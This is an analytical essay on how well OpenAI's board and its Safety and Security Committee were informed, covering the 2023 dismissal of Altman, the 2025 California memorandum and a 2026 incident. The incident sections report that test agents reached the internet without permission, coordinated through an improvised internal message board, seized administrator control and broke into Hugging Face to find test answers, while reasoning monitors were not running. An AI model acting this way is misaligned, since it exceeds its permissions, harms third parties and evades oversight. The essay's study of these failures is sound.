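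In the deposition, Sutskever said he had thought about Altman's removal for a year and had put together a memo on request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives the impression of a longer investigation than he described.

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. She also talked to the directors herself. According to Field, Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had added significantly to its concerns.

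Murati's position is less clear. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". But she also called her criticism "completely management related", and she wanted Altman back after he was dismissed. Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have changed her mind, or she may never have wanted the board to go that far.

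### What the directors checked

The directors could confirm some things for themselves. They knew what Altman had and hadn't told them about ChatGPT, and they had his emails about the Startup Fund.

The directors also found one apparent falsehood by comparing accounts. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised its rival Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director denied it, according to Robertson and colleagues. She was presumably McCauley, the only other woman still on the board. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner himself. The independent directors therefore had reason to fear losing a vote, which may help explain their haste.

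They took much of the memo on trust. Sutskever had witnessed some of the events in it, such as Altman telling him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, but a good deal of it came from Murati alone. One allegation was that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated an unflattering claim about how Brockman had left an earlier job, without asking Brockman.

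When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, including the executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up on this suggestion and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. Toner acknowledged that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files.

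A few more questions might have uncovered more about the claims in the memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying about the legal advice without having spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the safety review had gone ahead. Murati knew, and *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that she made sure it went ahead.

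If she is right, Toner was wrong to think OpenAI had skipped the review, and a single question to Murati could have corrected the mistake. Altman's statement about the legal advice would still have counted against him.

Sutskever has since called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to speak favorably of it. But he did not retract the memo, and he said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

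### The case for giving no warning

The testimony suggests an argument for dismissing Altman as the directors did, although none of them seems to have set it out formally. A board cannot supervise a company without reliable information, and most of this board's information came through Altman, who had become unreliable. If the directors had told him of their doubts, he would have silenced the few people who were telling them more. They therefore had to dismiss him without notice.

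Two days after dismissing Altman, the directors said that his lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an officer's reports, but directors who seriously doubt the officer would struggle to claim that protection. OpenAI's directors didn't have to get their information from the chief executive, though. They could have asked the Deployment Safety Board for regular reports or hired an auditor.

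The evidence that Altman had become an unreliable source is fairly strong even without proof that he lied, because a chief executive who is sincerely wrong about which safety approvals exist is also unreliable. The directors' own discoveries matter more than the memo. Sutskever relied so heavily on Murati that their two accounts are often a single source.

The fear that Altman would cut off the board's other sources is the weakest part of the argument. It rested largely on Sutskever's judgment of Altman and on a section of the memo alleging "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman feedback. That section also drew on material from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended Murati's meetings with Altman. Sutskever and Murati were both backing Altman's return within days of his dismissal, which gives the fear some support. But the board had given Altman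 no warning, so secrecy did not keep these sources on its side either.

The directors could instead have used their right to inspect records to demand the safety board's approvals and any written legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. This would probably have alerted Altman, because his staff would have had to find the documents, and the company might have argued that some of them belonged to the subsidiary. To deal with that problem, the directors could have put Altman on leave and hired outside investigators at the same time. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were a majority of the six-member board, so they had the votes for this too.

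Suspending Altman might have set off the same revolt, but the directors could then have told staff that investigators were looking into specific concerns and would hear his side. A law firm later carried out a long inquiry with Altman back in charge, and many employees cooperated, though they might have spoken more freely in his absence. An inquiry was therefore possible even when he knew about it. The risk that he would interfere was a good reason to keep the first conversations secret, but a much weaker reason to skip an inquiry.

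### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop, as Robertson and colleagues report.

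The information gap had now reversed, and the directors knew things that almost everyone else needed to know. Their announcement on 17 November repeated the phrase "consistently candid" and gave no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors. Toner confirmed in her deposition that they had not sought input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

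OpenAI's own executives received little more explanation. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The executives also told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalls her replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

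The directors probably stayed silent partly because many of the details would have pointed to Murati, who was now running the company, as a source. They also hadn't checked much of the memo, and it would have been reckless to publish accusations that nobody had put to Altman. A proper inquiry would have given them something they could safely say.

Murati and the board were each waiting for the other to justify the dismissal. Murati could have told her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to its decision, but Toner complained that she "seemed totally uninterested" in doing so. Murati had reportedly told the directors that she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal.

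Meanwhile, Murati kept Altman informed. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, the two exchanged 78 text messages, which became evidence at the trial. She told him that the directors had explained to her "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive, and that they had picked Shear to replace her. Altman could follow their deliberations through her, while employees deciding whether to resign had almost no information. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff about "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice.

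Over that weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Toner called it "worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks ended almost at once.

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. They complained that "the process" of the dismissal had jeopardised their work. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The board gave way the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

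The directors had accused Altman of leaving them too poorly informed to do their job, but they then asked hundreds of employees to accept his dismissal on even less information. A fuller explanation might still not have won the employees over.

### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor, a technology executive, chaired the new board. He and the economist Larry Summers formed a committee to examine the dismissal, and in December 2023 it hired the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced. Neither man had served on the old board, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But they joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old directors left and a new board came in that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

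Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary, but not the report itself.

The lawyers found that "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had dismissed him on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or letting him respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

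WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted the board's "decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors gave their real reason for dismissing Altman. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right that he had not been candid, and it does not mention the launch of ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the Deployment Safety Board.

The lawyers also found that neither worries about "product safety or security" nor OpenAI's finances nor the pace of its model development had driven the decision. McCauley, however, agreed under oath that three disputes involving the Deployment Safety Board had contributed to it. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews and not to the danger of any particular product. But overseeing safety was a large part of this board's job, and readers of the summary could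 not learn from it that safety reviews were involved.

Taylor stressed the more reassuring findings. He told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the episode was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The new directors unanimously declared that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board. They also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline might give directors an independent source of information if they receive its reports, but the announcement does not specify who does.

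Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that the handling of the review troubled her "more than anything else" about the affair, because the public never learned what had really happened. Robertson and colleagues report that she directed the complaint at the law firm, WilmerHale. But the firm was working for the committee, so OpenAI probably decided what to publish. The company may have had good reasons to protect witnesses or to avoid giving material to people who might sue, but outsiders still had to take the new board's conclusions on trust.

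In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Toner said in her deposition that her reasons for the vote included Altman's "resistance of board oversight" and his "manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour.

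### Altman's answers and Schizer's evidence

At the Musk trial in May 2026, jurors watched McCauley say that employees had copied Altman's dishonesty until OpenAI had "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". Five days later, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

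Altman also told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

Altman was more specific about the Startup Fund. He testified that he never received any money from it, and that the tax problem arose because everyone else on the executive team held OpenAI equity. This reasonably answers the suspicion that he was profiting from the fund, but not the directors' complaint about his silence. Molo spent much of the cross-examination listing people who had called Altman dishonest, and Altman responded with general denials and little detail about what he had known at the time.

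Molo also played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him afterwards, Altman clarified that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. That is formally correct, but the directors rehired him when most of the company was threatening to leave, and his conditions included their departure. Their legal power was of little use without the staff's support, and they had told the staff too little to win that support.

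Schizer, the law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He also said that a nonprofit's board could properly dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing its mission.

Schizer estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case, and he had never testified as an expert before. One of OpenAI's lawyers, Randall Jackson, pressed him on his ignorance of AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand the technology to judge what a nonprofit's directors ought to do, which seems right. His standard supports the directors' view that withholding information from a board can justify dismissal, but it isn't evidence that Altman withheld anything, and it doesn't settle whether they should have heard him out first.

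### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limits. Molo pointed out in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The jury also made no finding on Altman's candour with his directors, so the verdict does not settle whether they were right about him.

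The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would find it difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. No ruling on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A new trial would be about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, which the jury could decide without ruling on what Altman told his board.

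## OpenAI's safety committee: its rights to information and the incidents of 2026

Six months after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can now stop the release of a model, and its chair has a written right to much of the information that the company's directors receive. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems after employees at several levels had noticed signs of trouble. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about those signs.

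### A committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024 and said it had begun training its next major model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (who also chaired the board), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman himself. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

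This committee can't have lacked information, since its members included the people who ran the company's safety work. But those members were reviewing their own work, and an employee who doubted Altman's decisions would have had to tell the committee so in front of him.

The board changed the arrangement that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members, none of them a company executive. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June.

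OpenAI promised its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on how models behaved after release. It would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

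The written terms required OpenAI to brief the new committee, an improvement on what the old board had. In 2022 the directors relied on Altman to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had approved, and what he told them was wrong. The new committee would examine safety assessments itself, and OpenAI wrote that the committee had already done so for the o1 model. An executive could still present test results misleadingly, but would find it harder to report an approval that had not been given.

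Leaders had to brief the committee about major releases, but this requirement did not clearly cover models that OpenAI only tested or used internally. The reports on "future models" might cover such models, depending on what managers included. The meetings with safety staff came closest to an independent source of information, but OpenAI did not specify who would choose the staff representatives or whether executives would attend.

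The committee also comes last in OpenAI's process for deciding which safeguards a powerful model needs. Under the company's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. The committee oversees those decisions. To do that well, it has to know what the group recommended, especially when the leaders rejected it.

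### What the California memorandum added

In October 2025 OpenAI completed its restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board of directors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions set out in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four paragraphs of the memorandum affect what the safety committee can learn.

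Paragraph 9 keeps the committee under the nonprofit, with the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a document of 15 September 2024. It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the 2024 document is apparently not public. OpenAI has not published the contract either, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval. The memorandum does quote one phrase from the 2024 document, which puts the company's safety practices for "model development and deployment" under the committee's review. The word "development" suggests that the committee's remit includes models still in testing.

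A committee that has the right to approve an action should get advance notice of it, because it can't approve something it doesn't know about. But someone at the company first has to recognise that the action concerns safety. A manager who sees restarting a test as routine engineering would not think to ask the committee for approval.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and must not sit on the company's. Under paragraph 10, the chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives "all information regularly shared" with that board, plus any additional information the board gets about the safety and security of AI.

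Both parts of that right depend on what the executives tell the company's board. If they don't tell the board about an event, the chair won't learn of it through paragraph 10. If the rule had applied in 2022, the chair would not have learned of Microsoft's test in India through it, because Altman did not mention the test to the board. The chair would also have received the same wrong statement about the three enhancements to GPT-4 as every other director.

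The drafters were probably trying to solve the narrower problem that a chair who was not a director of the company could easily have missed papers its directors received. Paragraph 10 prevents that. It lets Kolter know as much as the directors do, but they can be as badly informed as the old board was.

Paragraph 11 allows the committee to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

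Paragraph 13 offers the widest access. It calls for another contract, under which the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models, technical tools and the company's employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could probably use this to assign company researchers to the committee or to get access to an unreleased model.

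However, someone has to ask, and the right to do so belongs to the nonprofit, not the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted ten directors of the nonprofit that September, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nine of the ten people deciding a dispute over resources would have belonged to both sides.

These information rights are enforceable, because Attorney General Bonta can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. A 2024 blog post had included no such means of enforcement. But Bonta also depends on OpenAI for information. According to the memorandum, he relied on facts the company supplied, and he is to learn about later developments largely from regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and senior staff. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum for the nonprofit, which had few people of its own who could sign because it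 did not make its first full-time hires until the following March.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence of how the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed releases too, and that the company had not pushed back.

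This sworn testimony from the person best placed to know is enough to show that the committee does more than approve what it receives. However, it is a chair's account of his own committee, and the quoted passages don't identify the models or the members' concerns. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm.

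Kolter's remark about data matters more here than the two formal delays. If a company is eager to release a model and the committee will not finish its review without an answer, the executives have a strong reason to provide one. The power to halt releases therefore also works as a right to information. Meta's Oversight Board can record that Meta left a question unanswered, but it cannot hold up a product launch to get an answer.

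The committee's power to delay a release puts pressure on OpenAI to answer its questions only when a release is pending. If OpenAI is testing a research model that it never means to sell, there is no release for a slow reply to delay.

### Part-time directors and a new member

The committee's members have other work. Kolter runs a university department, for instance, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and the staff it had announced worked on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at the trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

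OpenAI publishes little about the committee's resources, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about. It could also borrow company employees under paragraph 13. They would bring expertise, but the executives whose decisions the committee reviews would control their jobs and promotions. A few assistants hired by the nonprofit would know less about the models at first but would be freer to report what they found.

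In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. When he joined the board he was an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had evaluated advanced models. He agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and all OpenAI matters there.

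A safety report can be accurate and still omit the test that mattered, and directors without technical training may not notice. More briefings can't solve this problem, but appointing Christiano, who has designed and run such tests, helps.

Christiano also sits outside the company's board, which he attends as a non-voting observer. The memorandum required the nonprofit to have a second director who was not on that board within a year of the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain had complained that none had been named. His appointment seems to meet the requirement about a month before the deadline. However, Paragraph 10 promises information only to the chair, and the Foundation's announcement does not say which papers Christiano will receive as an observer. Like other members, he has another job, so his appointment does little to ease the committee's shortage of time.

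### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using many copies that worked as agents, planning and carrying out tasks on their own. Although no person had told them to, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, ran code on its servers and copied four private code repositories.

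Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a smaller part came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the events in a long technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. Readers can use the two documents to reconstruct in fair detail who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI is known to have known |
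|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal system | Nobody |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking test | On-call responders, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | Incident responders and their leaders |
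| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Staff who asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to connect the break-in with OpenAI's own agents | Security staff and executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public | Everyone |

The first message dates from the day Kolter testified. OpenAI traced it only later, so he could not have known about it.

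Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which is a useful distinction. In May the agents' behaviour was new, and, as OpenAI argues, its importance is much easier to see in hindsight. The alert of 27 June was an ordinary security warning that people investigated. By 5 July staff had found that agents controlled part of the company's own infrastructure, which would be serious whoever or whatever had done it.

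OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. But according to its technical report, on 27 June, eight days earlier, responders had linked the suspicious activity to agents using an internal system as an "improvised message board". Either this finding did not reach the leaders or they did not take it in. A team had also seen similar activity in late May, so this was the second time that such information did not get through to the leaders.

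OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, reported one of them to the maker of the affected software and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by the next day. The company has since admitted that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident.

This largely fits the failure in which executives themselves don't know about a problem. But some bad news reached senior management, as it did at Boeing.

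### The warnings that reached executives

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The reporters had seen the emails. The Straits Times published the article the same day as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

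In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Executives told the two employees that testing had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly inaccurate, because the executives replied. They seem to have understood the concern and decided that the schedule mattered more. That makes the emails more significant for the committee than the signs in May. Better internal reporting would not have helped, since the warning had already reached the top of the company. It is unclear whether it went any further.

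Events supported the employees' general point. OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it confirmed that they were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The published accounts don't establish that the employees had these tests in mind, so their emails may have been a general warning about monitoring rather than a prediction of this incident.

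*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. In this reply, he did not dispute the emails' existence or contents, or say whether the internal channels, including the anonymous hotline of 2024, lead to the committee.

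According to the same summary, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Altman was the only executive on either board, by Not For Private Gain's count. If the employees are right, he could have answered every question from the directors honestly and still left out things about security that Brockman and Stuckey knew and he did not. The directors would have needed to hear those things from Brockman or Stuckey.

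Marcus argued that management should go and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. Liability would be hard to establish under Delaware's bad-faith standard for the months before the incident, but the directors' position is different now that a newspaper has reported the warnings.

### When the committee found out

The committee was involved by 24 July at the latest, when a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Not For Private Gain traces a similar statement to the company's announcement of 21 July. The committee therefore probably heard about the break-in within a day or so of 20 July, when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

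What the committee knew before then is much less certain. In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in the events leading up to the break-in, or whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The coalition asked OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done in response.

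OpenAI's two publications of 26 August don't give a date. The shorter post does not mention the committee. In the technical report, OpenAI says staff reported regularly to "executive leadership" once the response was under way. In a closing passage, it adds that the investigation and repairs went through its established safety review process, and it describes the committee's job in one general sentence.

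Management probably did not tell the committee about the signs of late May and 27 June, because the leaders who would have done so apparently did not know about them. One of the safety team's representatives could have mentioned the strange behaviour in a meeting with the committee, but nothing published suggests that this happened.

The events of 5 to 7 July are harder to excuse. Leaders knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal system, and the tests did not resume for another two days. If the committee's approval right covers testing, the restart arguably needed its approval, but if the right covers only releases, the company could restart the tests without telling the committee. The contract that would settle this is not public. Kolter could have learned of the problem under paragraph 10 only if the executives had told the company's board, and whether they did is also unknown.

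Executives had had the employees' emails for even longer. The memorandum's wording did not oblige them to pass the emails on, even though the emails concerned safety. Paragraph 10 covers only what the company's board receives, and the other three paragraphs do not mention complaints from staff.

The company's policies did not fill the gap. Not For Private Gain explains that the Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally as well as to those it releases. But OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not reflect the committee's position under the new nonprofit or the committee's power to halt models. On 28 May 2026, two days after agents first reached the internet on their own, OpenAI published a second policy, which mostly concerns models that outsiders can use, to comply with Californian and European rules.

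In its technical report, OpenAI has since promised a stricter procedure for reporting cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The company will define which behaviour staff must escalate, how they should do it, which teams must respond, and who can pause or restart the work. This should help with the failures of May and June. However, none of these four parts mentions the committee, so the published procedure covers how warnings move up within the company but not when they must reach a director.

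Another incident followed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the company's response. OpenAI has cut off live internet access during advanced training, and a central system can stop a model within 35 seconds of an order. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

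The extra review could matter a good deal for the committee because its promised briefings have centred on major releases, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never going to have a major release. With a review before staff start using a model, OpenAI could brief the directors earlier, but it is unclear whether it includes them. It is also unclear whether the committee had any say in the September pause.

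Paragraph 17 of the memorandum also requires the company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to explain what the committee knew and did. No report had appeared by early September. It is uncertain whether OpenAI has given that explanation since then, and the committee's minutes would be better evidence than any summary by the company.

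### A letter to the committee

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

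In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not accuse anyone of hiding the incident from the committee or say when the committee learned of the early signs. Their main claim is that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They wrote that until then they had been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly".

The dismissed employees had reason to present their own conduct favorably, and they name no colleague who has kept quiet. But they had worked with these colleagues until the week before, and a sudden dismissal would plausibly make others more careful, whatever the reason for it.

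Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with "board members and the C-suite", which suggests that the committee's sources had been better than the formal rules imply. If he had, at least one researcher could talk to directors without going through several layers of management. The letter does not name the directors or mention whether any sat on the committee. Such an informal connection also depends on the researcher feeling safe, and it ends when the company dismisses them.

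OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The letter answers several allegations about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The public evidence does not show who is right.

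That dispute matters less to the committee than what the remaining employees believe. OpenAI could have had good grounds for all three dismissals and still have left its staff unsure what they may tell a director. The researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns internally. Some of those organisations have since begun working inside OpenAI under the terms of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers did not ask for a protected way to reach the committee, although the two employees who emailed the executives would have needed one.

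## What briefings, document access and independent sources would have changed

A company can help its overseers by letting them inspect its records, requiring executives to brief them before certain events, or giving them a source of information that executives do not control. A short clause in a contract, charter or board resolution is enough to set up any of these arrangements. It is less clear whether, with them in place, the overseers of DeepMind Health, Axon, Meta and OpenAI would have learned the important facts in time or could have done anything about them.

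Anyone can write a rule that would have caught an incident they already know about, so a fairer test is whether someone could plausibly have written the rule beforehand.

### Inspecting the records

A right to inspect could read:

> If any member asks in writing for records on safety, product releases or executives' conflicts of interest, including a subsidiary's records, the company must hand them over within five working days. If it does not, the overseer may suspend the release or test concerned until it does.

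OpenAI's directors probably had most of this already, since Delaware law let them demand the parent's records. The clause would have spared them an argument over the subsidiary's files and possibly a court case. But it would not have solved their main difficulty, which was not knowing what to ask for.

Document access would have helped most with the three enhancements to GPT-4. When Altman said that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three, any director could have asked for the written approvals. If Toner's account is right, two would have been missing, and OpenAI's board could have held those enhancements back. This assumes that the safety board recorded its decisions, which is uncertain given how informal its procedures were. A director could have made the request without suspecting Altman of anything. A board can make such requests routine by requiring the reviewers' signed decision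 before it accepts that a model has passed a review.

The same habit would probably have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its review, which former insiders still dispute. Directors could have answered the question about the Startup Fund at once from the ownership papers, but they had no reason to ask for them until outsiders brought up the fund at dinner, and by then an email was enough to find out.

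Meta's Oversight Board could ask questions but had no general right to see documents. It knew about cross-check by May 2021. If it could have demanded Meta's internal assessments of the system then, it might have read the 2019 review about four months before the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it. There was no product launch to suspend if Meta refused, so the penalty would have had to be something else, perhaps a fixed payment into the trust that funds the board.

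DeepMind Health's reviewers and Axon's ethics board would have gained little from a stronger right to request documents. They already got most of what they asked for, and they could not ask for documents about plans they had not heard of.

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) gives some evidence on how often directors ask for more than management gives them. It uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes record 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates, or about six per meeting.

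Two-thirds of the items involved supervising management. Directors asked for further information or an update on 8% of items, and management gave them more than one option to choose from on only 1%. When they voted, they disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, 2.5% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3%, but the main text uses that figure for votes that were not unanimous.)

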